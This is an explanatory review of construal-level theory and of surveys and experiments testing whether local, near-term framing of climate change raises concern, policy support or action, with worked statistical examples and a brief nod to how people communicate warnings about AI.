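# Reducing the psychological distance of climate change, and what the evidence implies for warnings about AI

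## Construal-level theory and its four kinds of distance, 1998 to 2010

Psychological distance is how far away something feels from oneself, here and now. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues write in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing* that people commonly place the consequences of climate change in other countries, among other people and beyond their own lifetimes, although in some parts of the world more people now recognise that the damage has begun. Researchers have therefore often advised climate communicators to make the problem feel close by talking about local and present damage and using personal stories, metaphors and vivid images. Presenting climate change so that it feels closer in time, place or social terms is called proximising. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, describes reducing the distance as a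 frequent suggestion for getting people to act. People who warn about AI face a similar choice when they decide whether to tell an audience that very powerful systems may be only a few years away.

The advice depends on three assumptions: that people see the problem as remote, that a message can make it feel close, and that feeling close makes people act or support policy. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true. A farmer who has lost crops in three dry summers may already feel close to climate change, leaving no distance for a message to reduce. A leaflet about local flooding may not make the problem feel any closer to its readers. Or it may make the problem feel closer but change nothing else, because readers do not know what they could usefully do or think flood defences are the council's job. Surveys can establish whether people see climate change as remote, but it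 takes an experiment to find out whether a message changes that feeling and whether the change affects what people do.

The theoretical backing for the advice came from construal-level theory, a social psychology account of how people think about things outside their immediate experience. Participants in its founding experiments thought about locking doors, painting rooms and moving house, not about climate.

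### From distance to abstraction

*Climate Change From a Distance* traces the idea that felt distance shapes behaviour, which predates construal-level theory, to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. His field theory explained behaviour by the distances and forces that people perceive between themselves and other people, events, goals and memories. Construal-level theory sorts these distances into four kinds: when something happens (time), where (place), to whom (social distance) and whether it happens at all (likelihood). An event next week is closer than one in ten years, and one across the street is closer than one overseas. A friend, or a stranger similar to oneself, is closer than a dissimilar stranger, and a probable event is closer than an improbable one.

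A construal is a person's mental picture of something, and the construal level is how abstract (high) or concrete (low) that picture is. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest is likely to have a high-level construal of the wedding, as well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she has a low-level construal, made up of details such as what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

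Yaacov Trope of New York University and Nira Liberman of Tel Aviv University, who developed the theory, gave a test in *Temporal Construal* (2003) for telling high-level features of an event from low-level ones. Changing a high-level feature changes the meaning of the event a great deal, while changing a low-level feature makes little difference. For example, replacing the couple would make it a different wedding, but changing the hotel would not.

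An event can be near or distant in all four ways at once. A flood in the reader's own town next year is close in time and place, and it would affect her neighbours. If the river has burst its banks twice in the past decade, the flood also seems likely. A flood abroad in 2080 is distant in time and place, would affect strangers, and depends on projections that she may doubt. The theory predicts that the local flood will bring to mind particular streets, sandbags and the terms of an insurance policy, while the distant one will bring to mind something like "rising seas" or "the cost of climate change". Because the two floods differ on all four distances, comparing them could not show which one made the difference, so the founding experiments varied one distance at a time.

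Trope and Liberman trace this effect of distance to what people ordinarily know about events. Details of an event, such as its setting and the alternatives to it, usually become available only as the event approaches, and people can often put off a decision until then. They therefore get used to thinking about distant things in outline and near things in detail. According to the theory, this habit persists even when they know exactly as much about the distant event as about the near one. The theory thus goes beyond the familiar point that people know less about the far future, and a fair test of it has to hold the information constant, which climate messages seldom do. A leaflet that replaces "coastal regions" with the names of local streets makes the flood seem closer, but it also gives the reader new information.

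Calderon and colleagues call the step from distance to abstraction the direct effect. The theory adds further effects on judgment and behaviour, which run through the construal: distance makes people think abstractly, and abstract thinking changes what they predict, prefer and do. For preferences the argument goes as follows. An option has one value when a person considers its general purpose and another when she considers its details. Distance gives more weight to the purpose, and nearness gives more weight to the details. Trope and Liberman put this in words, but as a formula it would be roughly

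V = wH + (1 − w)L

where V is how attractive the option seems, H is the value of its high-level features, L is the value of its low-level features, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with distance.

Wang and colleagues give an example that fits the formula, in which a person decides whether to attend a public protest. If the protest is a year away, she may consider mainly how much she cares about the issue. If it is tomorrow, she may consider whether she can easily get there. If the cause is worth +8 to her and the journey −4, then with w at 0.7 for a protest next year, the total is 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4, and she decides to go. With w at 0.3 for a protest tomorrow, the total is 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4, and she stays at home. These numbers are invented, but the theory predicts this reversal whenever the purpose is attractive and the details are inconvenient. The reversal is also a problem for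 the advice to make climate change feel closer, and later experiments on climate motivation had to address it.

The reversal means that, under construal-level theory, an option can gain value with delay. Most earlier research on time and choice was based on the assumption that outcomes lose value the further off they are. In a 2000 experiment that Trope and Liberman review, people considered two radios, one with good sound and a poor built-in clock, the other with poor sound and a good clock. Sound is the main purpose of a radio, and people preferred the one with good sound more strongly when choosing for the distant future than for the near future.

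### The two founding experiments

Liberman and Trope published the first experiments on distance in time in 1998. In the first part of Study 1, 32 participants imagined doing seven activities, either tomorrow or next year, and described each in their own words. The researchers counted a description as high-level if it fitted the pattern "I [description] by [activity]", as when a person broadens her horizons by reading a science fiction book. They counted it as low-level if it fitted the reverse, "I [activity] by [description]", as when she reads a science fiction book by flipping pages. People who imagined next year gave more high-level descriptions. For moving into a new apartment, *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* contrasts "starting a new life" with "packing and moving boxes".

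The second part of the study, which researchers have since repeated many times, used a questionnaire. The Behavior Identification Form, published by Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner in 1989, lists 25 everyday actions, each with an abstract description of why a person does it and a concrete description of how. "Locking a door", for instance, can be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". Respondents pick the description they prefer, and their score is the number of abstract choices. Vallacher and Wegner had meant the form to measure lasting differences between people, some of whom habitually think about purposes and others about procedures. Liberman and Trope used it to measure the effect of distance. They dropped six items that suited their participants badly, including joining the army and chopping down a tree, then asked one group to imagine doing the remaining 19 tomorrow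 and another to imagine doing them next year. The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions.

Fujita, Henderson and colleagues (2006) did the same for place, with 68 students at a university in New York City. Half the students imagined that they had moved to an apartment just outside New York, under 3 miles away, and half to one just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. They then chose descriptions for the 13 actions on the form that made sense in a new home. Those who imagined the Los Angeles apartment chose more abstract descriptions. In the published article, the students imagined helping a friend move, but when Calderon and colleagues asked for the original materials, these had the students moving themselves. Fujita and colleagues confirmed that they had used this version.

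Both designs are neat because only a few words about time or place differ between the groups. But there is some doubt about what those words changed in the experiment on place. A student who imagines living on the other side of the continent is imagining a bigger upheaval as well as a longer distance, and the upheaval might by itself prompt thoughts of fresh starts and purposes. Neither study involved a threat or measured whether anyone acted. They provide evidence about the direct effect but not the further effects.

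When Calderon's group prepared its replication, it tested five computerized measures of abstraction by explicitly telling people to imagine events either abstractly or concretely. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form changed as they should. But this questionnaire covers just one part of what the theory means by abstraction, the contrast between why and how, and leaves out others, such as the breadth of the categories people use. People also tend to find the abstract descriptions more pleasant than the concrete ones, so a respondent who picks the nicer-sounding phrase will look like an abstract thinker.

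### Reading the numbers

To compare experiments that use different scales, psychologists usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose that on the 19-item form the "tomorrow" group makes 9 abstract choices on average, the "next year" group makes 11, and the standard deviation in each group is 4. Then d is (11 − 9) / 4, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the "next year" group scores higher than about 69% of the "tomorrow" group, so the groups differ visibly but overlap a great deal. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small.

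Any such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. With 32 participants in two equal groups, a d of 0.5 would have an interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. That range includes no effect, a slight effect opposite to the prediction and a very large effect in the predicted direction. With 3,000 participants, the same d would have an interval from about 0.43 to 0.57. The results of the two founding experiments were large enough for their intervals to exclude zero, but samples of 32 and 68 were too small to estimate the effects precisely. The effects shrank when Calderon and colleagues repeated both studies with thousands of people.

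An experiment on distance also needs a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the message changed the felt distance. Calderon's group asked how close or distant an event tomorrow, or next year, feels in time, on a scale from 1 (very close) to 7 (very distant). Each participant answered a check for an experiment they had not taken part in, to limit the influence of earlier answers. If "tomorrow" averaged 2 and "next year" averaged 5, the wording would have changed the felt distance as intended. In another experiment, readers of a leaflet on local flooding might rate the felt distance of climate change at 4.1, while readers of a leaflet on floods abroad rate it at 4.2. If the two groups then donated the same amount to a climate charity, the result would show that the local leaflet failed to bring the problem closer, but not whether closeness would have made people give. Without the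 check, a reader could not tell a failure of the second assumption from a failure of the third.

### The general theory of 2010

The 1998 theory was about time, and in 2003 Trope and Liberman said only that they believed the same principles held for the other distances. They presented a general theory in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010). They proposed that thinking about the future, the past, faraway places, other people's points of view and things that might have happened are all forms of traversing psychological distance. The starting point is always the self in the here and now. People have to construe anything beyond their direct experience, and the further it lies from that experience, the more abstract the construal.

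*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* bases its case on three empirical claims. People associate the distances with one another, the distances affect construal in similar ways and are affected by it in return, and they have similar effects on prediction, preference and action. The first claim suggests that a message about one distance may shift the others too. Wang and colleagues point out that things in the far future also tend to feel uncertain, so a warning that moves a flood from 2080 to next year might also make it seem more probable. Reports on environmental commitments often use unemotional scientific language, wide time windows and vaguely defined regions. If abstract wording makes a subject feel remote, as the second claim implies, such a report could make climate change feel more distant to its readers even where it describes damage that is happening now.

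Studies using measures other than the Behavior Identification Form also supported the direct effect. Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* describes a 2002 study in which people sorted 38 objects, such as a tent and a toothbrush, into groups for a camping trip. They made fewer, broader groups when the trip was some months away than when it was the coming weekend. In another 2002 study, people listed what they expected to happen on a good day or a bad day. Good days looked better, and bad days looked worse, when they were a year away than when they were tomorrow. This fits the idea that people fill in a distant day from a stereotype of good or bad days, and it counts against the simpler explanation that the distant future just looks better.

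The further effects cover many kinds of behaviour. Calderon's group mentions experiments on how well people expect to do at a task in the near or distant future, how they judge an essay by someone similar or dissimilar to themselves, and how many hours they would volunteer soon or later on. Fujita, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Construal Levels and Self-Control*, a separate paper from the one about apartments, proposed that thinking abstractly about a situation increases self-control because it keeps a person's main purposes in view. As with the protest, the abstract view that goes with distance helps a person do what she thinks right. The theory can explain all of these results only if the direct effect holds. If distance has little influence on abstraction, an experiment on volunteering might still have found something real, but it would need a different explanation.

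### From the theory to the climate advice

The theory describes how people think about near and distant things, not whether people who feel close to a problem will try to solve it. Support for that step, the third assumption, has come largely from correlations. A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If five people rate how close climate change feels to them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rate their worry, in the same order, as 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, then those who feel closer are mostly more worried, and r is 0.8. It would be 1 if the two sets of answers matched exactly and −1 if they ran in opposite order. A value near 0 would mean that the answers had little or no straight-line relationship.

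Wang and colleagues report that people who feel closer to climate change tend to be more concerned about it, and that those who feel further away do less for the environment and support environmental policies less. These correlations don't show that making climate change feel closer will raise concern. Concern may come first, if people who already worry about the climate are more likely to notice floods near home. Something else may also explain both answers. Scepticism is the obvious candidate, because it correlates strongly with distance. Someone who thinks the whole subject is exaggerated may answer "far away" and "not worried" for that one reason, and their rating of distance would then partly express disbelief. A leaflet about the local river would have to overcome that disbelief, which is harder than correcting a mistaken impression of where and when the damage will fall.

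Wang's group also doubts that a theory built on simple stimuli applies to climate change. Choosing a phrase to describe locking a door involves no politics and hardly any emotion, whereas opinions about climate change involve values, feelings and trust in the speaker. Construals are also short-lived. A person can think of biodiversity loss first as the extinction of the western black rhino and then as ecological degradation, without changing her mind. A message may well prompt the concrete picture while she is reading it, but Wang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that such messages have longer or broader effects, such as changing how people perceive climate change or bringing about stronger environmental policies.

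## The first climate surveys and experiments, 2010 to 2013

The advice to make climate change feel closer circulated for years before anyone tested it on climate messages. Rayner and Malone suggested in *Nature* in 1997 that pointing to local damage would make the benefits of cutting emissions tangible, and so make people more likely to act. Surveys in Britain and the United States seemed to support them, because people rated the risks of climate change to society above the risks to themselves, and expected the worst effects in other places and later times. People across Europe were also concerned about climate change, yet many did little to cut their own emissions. The remoteness of climate change was a possible explanation, and communicators could try to make it feel less remote.

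The idea then passed into handbooks. In *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) cite a 2009 guide from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions at Columbia University as an example of this advice. In *Climate change communication*, the Australian Psychological Society lists "Make climate change here, now and for sure" as one of seven tips and tells communicators to bring the effects "close to home". By October 2011, the Sightline Institute, an American think tank, wrote in *Climate Change in My Back Yard?* (2011) that everyone had heard this advice "a million times", then told readers to stop talking about polar bears and future generations.

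These endorsements were not independent. *Bringing climate change into here and now*, by the British charity Climate Outreach, refers to "a large body of research" on the importance of reducing distance. The Australian Psychological Society lists Climate Outreach's guide to psychological distance among its resources, along with a later guide from the Columbia centre. Climate Outreach's guide was more cautious than most of the advice. According to a note by FDSD, a British foundation, it warns that managing distance takes more than choosing local over global examples and depends on the audience.

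In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist in Sydney, explains why the idea is popular. He had often used it in talks himself because it starts a conversation and engages people who are otherwise hard to reach. He now sees a risk of confusing an idea's appeal as a story with the evidence for it.

### The British survey of all four distances

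In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) set out to measure each of the four distances and relate them to what people felt and were willing to do. Interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,822 people aged 15 and over across Great Britain between January and March 2010. They filled quotas for gender, age and working status so that the sample would resemble the population.

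The researchers could choose between two theories with conflicting implications. Construal-level theory implies that distance should help people act on their core values, as with the protest that looks more worthwhile a year ahead. Goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from studies of how people perform tasks, implies that closeness should help. People do better with a specific goal than when told to do their best, so thinking about particular local effects might make it clearer what to do.

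For place, the researchers asked respondents how much they agreed that their local area was likely to be affected, and that climate change would mostly affect areas far away. They asked about these separately because a person can expect damage in both places. For social distance, respondents rated how much they agreed that climate change was likely to have a big impact on "people like me" and that it would mostly affect developing countries. For time, the researchers asked when, if ever, Britain would start to feel the effects.

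On most questions, more respondents saw climate change as close than as remote. Some 53% agreed that their local area was likely to be affected, and 30% disagreed. For impacts on people like themselves, the figures were 45% and 32%. Only 32% thought that climate change would mostly affect faraway areas, while 49% disagreed. When asked about timing, 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects, which was the most common answer. However, 46% thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries, and 36% did not. Many respondents evidently saw the problem as both near and far, so there was less psychological distance for a message about local damage to reduce than the handbooks assumed.

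Likelihood was harder to measure. The researchers asked about the causes of climate change, whether it was really happening, whether its seriousness was exaggerated, whether most scientists agreed that humans were causing it, and whether its effects were uncertain. They combined the first four questions into a scale of uncertainty. They left out the fifth, with which 70% of respondents agreed, because its answers did not correlate well with the others. The four questions in the scale mostly measure scepticism, but someone can accept all of climate science and still be unsure what the effects will be.

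The survey measured concern as the average of three questions, about climate change in general, its effects on the respondent and its effects on society. It measured readiness to act by how strongly respondents agreed that they were prepared to greatly reduce their energy use to help tackle climate change. The researchers then used regression, which estimates how strongly each answer is associated with an outcome among people who gave the same answers to the other questions. A coefficient of −0.30 for a measure of distance means that people one standard deviation higher on that measure are, on average, 0.30 standard deviations lower on the outcome.

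| Kind of distance (a higher score means more distant) | Concern | Readiness to cut energy use | Readiness, among people equally concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little impact on people like me | −0.300 | −0.189 | −0.083 |
| Local area unlikely to be affected | −0.176 | −0.101 | −0.039 (not significant) |
| Britain will feel the effects later | −0.119 | −0.077 | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Uncertainty about climate change | −0.350 | −0.178 | −0.055 (not significant) |
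| Mostly affects faraway areas | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.000 (not significant) | −0.005 (not significant) |
| Mostly affects developing countries | 0.025 (not significant) | 0.077 | 0.069 |

On four of the six measures, people who felt closer to climate change were more concerned and readier to act. Together, the six measures accounted for 54% of the variation in concern but only 18% of the variation in readiness to act. Uncertainty had the strongest link with concern, but its scale includes the question about exaggeration, which is close to a measure of concern itself.

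By contrast, people who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were slightly readier to cut their energy use, even when compared with people who were equally concerned. Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant victims may help people see their own behaviour in perspective, as construal-level theory would predict. But they also note that the belief may well be accurate, so it may be more common among people who know more about the subject, and those people may be readier to act for other reasons. The word "mostly" is also ambiguous, since people may agree because they think Bangladesh will suffer terribly or because they think Britain will escape. The link, with a coefficient of 0.077, is less than half as strong as the one for impacts on people like oneself. The result casts doubt on the idea that distance always discourages action, but it is too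 weak to support a campaign built on distant suffering.

### Why the survey could not show that a message would work

In June 2012 the University of Nottingham issued a press release, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, that presented the survey as guidance for communicators. In it Spence said that people would be more likely to act sustainably "if we make it more real". The release also recommended telling people about the global effects and severity of the problem. The published article makes similar recommendations but includes the caution that "causality cannot be identified, only assumed" from the data. Participants answered all the questions in a single interview, and the survey did not test any messages.

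One analysis in the article only appears to solve this problem. The researchers combined all the measures into a single distance score and calculated how much of its link with readiness was accounted for by concern. On the original scales, each extra point of distance went with 0.573 points less readiness and 0.727 points less concern. Among people at the same distance, each extra point of concern went with 0.596 points more readiness. Concern therefore accounted for −0.727 × 0.596, or about −0.433, roughly three-quarters of the total. The remaining −0.140 is the link between distance and readiness among people who are equally concerned.

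The researchers chose the order in which closeness produces concern and concern produces readiness to act. The data would fit just as well if concern came first and made people feel closer to the problem.

Political outlook could also produce the correlation, even if closeness had no influence on concern. Suppose 200 people divide evenly into two political camps. In the first camp, 80 of the 100 people feel close to climate change and 80 are worried about it, but those who feel close are no more likely to be worried than those who don't. In the second camp, only 20 feel close and 20 are worried, and the two are again unrelated.

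| Invented example | Feel close, and are worried | Feel distant, and are worried |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Second camp | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

A pollster who ignored politics would find that people who feel climate change is close are more than twice as likely to be worried about it. But within each political camp, the worried share is the same whether people feel it is close or distant, so a leaflet that made every reader feel it was close would not worry anyone new. The regressions in the British survey did not include political outlook, so they could not rule out that politics explained the link between closeness and concern. Spence and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who expect larger effects expect more of them to reach their own area. In that case, people's judgment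 of how bad the problem is would explain both their concern and their sense of closeness.

An experiment avoids these difficulties by assigning messages to people at random. With enough participants, the groups will have similar shares of worriers, sceptics and supporters of each party, so any later difference between them must come from the messages or from chance. Surveys and experiments can produce different results even within one article. *Climate Change From a Distance* reports two Australian surveys, of 217 and 216 people, in which those who felt closer to climate change did more for the environment. In its experiment with 319 people, attempts to change distance and construal level did not increase behaviour such as donations.

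The two methods may also measure different things. Keller and colleagues point out that surveys treat distance as a fairly stable belief, while experiments treat it as a passing state that a message can change in one session. A lifelong sense that climate change threatens one's home may have effects that reading a leaflet for ten minutes cannot produce. This would explain why a survey and an experiment disagree, but it would not help a communicator who can only use a brief message.

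### Floods in Cardiff or Rome

Spence and Pidgeon, who also co-wrote the survey, had already published an experiment in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change* (2010). They recruited 161 psychology students in Cardiff, 139 of them women, who took part online for course credit. Each student read about 900 words on the effects of climate change, adapted from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The local version described damage in Britain, particularly South Wales, and included a map of Cardiff under 5 and 10 metres of sea-level rise. The distant version described damage in continental Europe and included a similar map of Rome. Photographs of flooded streets looked British in the local version and continental in the distant one.

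The researchers also varied the wording. Half the students in each group read about what people would gain by limiting climate change, for instance that it would prevent further winter floods. The other half read about what they would lose by not limiting it, namely that winter floods would increase. Combining distance and wording gave four versions of the text, so the researchers could test the effects of both on the same 161 people.

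Earlier surveys had shown that people in Britain expected the worst damage elsewhere, so Spence and Pidgeon predicted that the local version would make climate change seem less severe. Students who read about Europe did rate its severity higher, averaging 4.04 on a five-point scale against 3.81 for those who read about Britain, an effect size of about 0.35 (confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.66). The questions were about climate change as a whole, so the local text made the entire problem seem less severe than the distant text did.

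Distance may not be the whole explanation, because the distant text also described more widespread damage. It referred to warming "all over Europe" and floods in many areas around the world, while the local text referred to warming "all over Britain" and floods in many parts of the UK. The "distant" place was also a European city that the students probably knew, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would have responded to floods in Bangladesh.

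The distance of the damage made no significant difference to attitudes to limiting climate change, which matter more to the advice. The local group averaged 3.78 and the distant group 3.60, an effect size of about 0.2 in favour of the local text. With a sample of this size, the confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. The result is compatible with either no effect or a worthwhile one, so it does not prove that local messages fail.

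The manipulation check measured how interesting, involving, relevant and pertinent students found the text, but not how near or far climate change felt to them. Students who read the local text found it more personally relevant (3.13 against 2.75), but it did not significantly improve their attitudes. It is unknown whether the local text also made climate change feel closer.

The wording had a clearer effect on attitudes. Students who read about gains had more favourable attitudes to limiting climate change than those who read about losses (3.84 against 3.54, an effect size of about 0.33). They also rated climate change as slightly more severe (3.95 against 3.90), but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how afraid the students were and how much they remembered. The loss texts, however, caused more fear, and students recalled about seven points from them,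 compared with five from the gain texts. Students who recalled more also tended to have more favourable attitudes. The change of wording had much the same effect in local and distant texts, so the experiment gave no sign that closeness works better with one wording than the other.

Each student also rated efforts to limit climate change twice, once from a purely personal perspective and once as a member of society. The social ratings were higher, at 3.87 compared with 3.56. This raises doubts about advice to make the issue personal, at least for students in a country where people expected others to suffer more.

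### Local and global posters in British Columbia

Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford of the University of Victoria published a larger experiment in January 2013, and its result seemed more favorable to the advice. Their 324 participants lived in three regions of British Columbia: the Kootenays, the Okanagan and Vancouver Island. One group saw information about the effects of climate change on their own region, another about its global effects, and a third saw no message. All then answered questions about their engagement with climate change and their attachment to where they lived.

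Engagement was significantly higher in the group with the local message than in the group with no message, but not significantly higher than in the group with the global message. The comparison with the global message is the one that a communicator who has already decided to discuss climate change needs, because she is choosing between local and global examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average engagement was 3.0 with no message, 3.2 with the global message and 3.3 with the local one, with a standard deviation of 1. With 108 people in each group, a difference between two groups would have to reach about 0.27 to be significant. The local message's gain of 0.3 over no message would be significant, but the global message's gain of 0.2 would not. Yet two-thirds of the local message's apparent benefit would come from telling people about climate change at all, and only a third from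 making the message local. Local information could easily have a real advantage of 0.1, but detecting it would take a much larger experiment.

People who were more attached to their region were more engaged, as were women. Participants could not be randomly assigned an attachment to the Okanagan, so this part of the study is correlational and has the same weaknesses as the British survey. Green wrote in a summary for communicators, published by the University of Florida, that people are more likely to respond when calls to action "emphasize threats to local communities or target women". But the experiment had not shown that local threats work better than global ones, or compared messages aimed at women with messages aimed at men.

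## Experiments that compared near and far impacts, 2015 to 2019

When they wrote *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered* (2016), Brügger, Morton and Dessai knew of only four experiments on whether describing nearby damage makes people readier to act on climate change. None clearly supported the advice to describe nearby damage. Two were the Cardiff and British Columbia studies. In the third, from 2008, Shwom, Dan and Dietz gave Americans information about climate trends in either their region or the whole country, and the two groups did not differ in their support for climate policies. In the fourth, Schoenefeld and McCauley found no overall difference in intentions or policy support between people who read local information, global information or none. According to Keller and colleagues, that experiment had only 99 participants, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

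The British Columbia posters also differed in both topic and distance. The global poster was about rising sea levels, while the local ones were about forest fires, a beetle infestation or rising sea levels, depending on the region. A forest fire may hold people's attention better than rising sea levels, whether it is nearby or far away.

### What the theory predicts for motivation

Construal-level theory itself makes these results less puzzling. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) argued in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* that the theory gives no reason to expect closeness to raise motivation. In the theory, distance changes what people base a decision on, and a distant event can still matter to them if it will become relevant to them at some point.

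In an experiment published by Ledgerwood, Trope and Chaiken in 2010, people who evaluated a policy due to start soon relied on details such as other people's opinions, while those who expected the same policy further in the future relied on their own values, as the theory predicts. By the same logic, a near message about climate change should make readers think of the price of insulation or the wait for a bus, while a distant one should make them think of how much they care about nature and other people. Many climate-friendly choices take money or effort now and bring little direct benefit to the person who makes them, so a near message could make people with strong environmental values less willing to act, as with the protest.

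The prediction can be written as an equation for one person's support for climate policy:

support = a + bN + cF + kNF

A reader's support can be modelled as a + bN + cF + kNF, where N is 1 if she read a near message and 0 if she read a distant one, and F is her fear of climate change, in standard deviations above the average. The usual advice assumes that b is positive, so that a near message raises support in a person of average fear. Construal-level theory predicts instead that k is positive, so that fear raises support more after a near message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 3.5, b and c are 0, and k is 0.3. Every reader then scores 3.5 after the distant message, but after the near message a frightened reader (F = 1) scores 3.8 and a calm one (F = −1) scores 3.2. The average score is the same for both messages, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude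 that distance had no effect.

In their 2015 review, Brügger and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that near messages work for everyone. First, people care about different places. Someone with deep roots in a town may respond to a threat to it, while someone who has lived on three continents may care more about the planet as a whole, and some people feel attached to no place. Second, a threat to a place someone loves is unpleasant to think about. People who see nothing effective or affordable to do about it may avoid the subject, doubt the science or decide that the problem is for governments to solve, in which case the message backfires.

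The review also considers people who have already experienced extreme weather. In 2011, Spence, Poortinga, Butler and Pidgeon found that Britons with recent experience of flooding were more concerned about climate change, and more willing to save energy, than other Britons. Other researchers found no such difference after extreme weather. The results were more consistent among people who believed that climate change had caused what they experienced. Someone who blames a flood on blocked drains may not feel any closer to climate change after living through it.

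### Fear and scepticism as grounds for a decision

Brügger, Morton and Dessai tested the theory's prediction in two experiments. They treated fear as concrete information because it is an immediate reaction, and scepticism as abstract because it consists of general beliefs about whether climate change is real, serious and caused by humans. They expected people with a near perspective to rely more on fear and people with a distant perspective to rely more on scepticism. Treating fear as concrete is open to question, because the researchers count anticipation as an abstract emotion on the grounds that it concerns the future, and much of the fear of climate change also concerns the future.

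In the first experiment, 80 psychology students at a British university, 82% of them women, read a short text on the causes and consequences of climate change. The near and distant versions differed in three phrases. For example, summers had become hotter and drier "in the UK" in the near version and "all over the world" in the distant one. The distant version was therefore distant only in the sense of being global, since it also covered Britain.

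The students then rated their fear, their scepticism, the risks of climate change, their support for policies and their own intentions. Average support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 on a five-point scale after the near text and 3.54 after the distant one. Intentions to cut emissions averaged 3.43 in both groups. Support for adaptation, meaning measures such as flood defences that limit the harm from climate change, also barely differed. With 80 people, however, the effect size for policy support has a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.5, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

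The predicted differences appeared in how strongly fear and scepticism were associated with the other answers. The table gives regression coefficients on the same scale as those from the British survey.

| Outcome | Predictor | After the near text | After the distant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear | 0.34 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Perceived risk | Scepticism | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.58 |
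| Support for policies to cut emissions | Fear | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.32 |
| Support for adaptation policies | Scepticism | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.60 |

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the results for perceived risk. Students who had read the near text judged statements such as "Water shortages will occur where I live", while the others judged whether shortages would occur worldwide. A student can doubt that her own town will run short of water without doubting climate change, so scepticism may have mattered less in the near group simply because of the questions. The policy questions avoid this problem because they were the same for everyone. But the researchers compared the role of fear and of scepticism between the two groups on five outcomes, and found a difference in only four of the ten comparisons, the ones shown. None of the four concerned what students intended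 to do themselves, and sceptical students were less willing to act whichever text they had read.

It is also unclear whether the text changed how students thought. As a check, the students sorted 30 effects of climate change, such as famine and migration, into groups. As with the objects for the camping trip, those who read the distant version should have made fewer groups, but they made 4.42 on average, compared with 4.29 for those who read the near version. The researchers did not ask the students how close climate change felt.

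The second experiment was larger and had stronger materials. The new text mentioned places more than 20 times, including South Wales, East Anglia and the Thames Estuary in the near version and Bangladesh, Tuvalu and the Maldives, among others, in the distant one. Because students who are more afraid of climate change may differ from others in many ways, the researchers also tried to vary fear directly, using two versions of a three-minute video. The frightening version had dramatic music, thunder, a car swept away by water and cow carcasses on dry land, and warned that temperatures could rise by up to 6.5°C by 2100. The milder version had neutral music, a parked car with water up to its lights and live sheep on dry ground, and gave a figure of 2.4°C.

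The 330 participants, all living in Britain and 32 years old on average, each watched one video and read one text. The frightening video caused more fear, with an average rating of 2.55 against 2.01. But it made no significant difference to perceived risk, policy support or intentions, whichever text people had read. The predicted pattern returned only when the researchers used people's own ratings of their fear in place of the randomly assigned videos. Fear then had a coefficient of 0.37 for perceived risk among people who read the near text and 0.14 among those who read the distant one, and the figures for intentions were almost the same. Policy support still showed no such difference. Letting the fear coefficient differ between the two texts explained only about 1% more of the variation in perceived risk or intentions.

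The prediction's failure when the researchers used videos to induce fear matters more than its success when participants reported their own fear, because only the videos could show that fear was the cause. Brügger and colleagues suggest several explanations for the different results. People may feel afraid because they see a risk, rather than the reverse. Attachment to a place may make people both more afraid and more responsive to news about it. Or the ratings may reflect a lasting tendency to be fearful, which a three-minute video cannot create. The researchers did not measure scepticism in the larger experiment, so the claim that distant messages make people rely on scepticism depends on the experiment with 80 students.

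The second experiment tests the usual advice more precisely than the first. Policy support averaged 3.37 after the near text and 3.36 after the distant one, with a confidence interval for the effect size from about −0.2 to 0.2. Intentions were slightly lower after the near text (3.40 against 3.45), a difference well within what chance could produce. Readers of the near text rated the risks to themselves and their area about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, but they were no more willing to act or to support policies.

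Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether feeling close makes people act, because the text hardly made them feel closer. On a scale with questions such as whether climate change felt "like tomorrow" or "like thousands of years away", the near group averaged 3.33 and the distant group 3.59, an effect size of 0.2 that was not quite significant. The expected effect on policy support is roughly this change multiplied by the effect of closeness on support. If every standard deviation of closeness raised support by 0.3 standard deviations, an invented but generous figure, the text would raise support by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. An effect that small would also be of little use to a communicator, even if it were real.

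### Moving the date and redrawing the map

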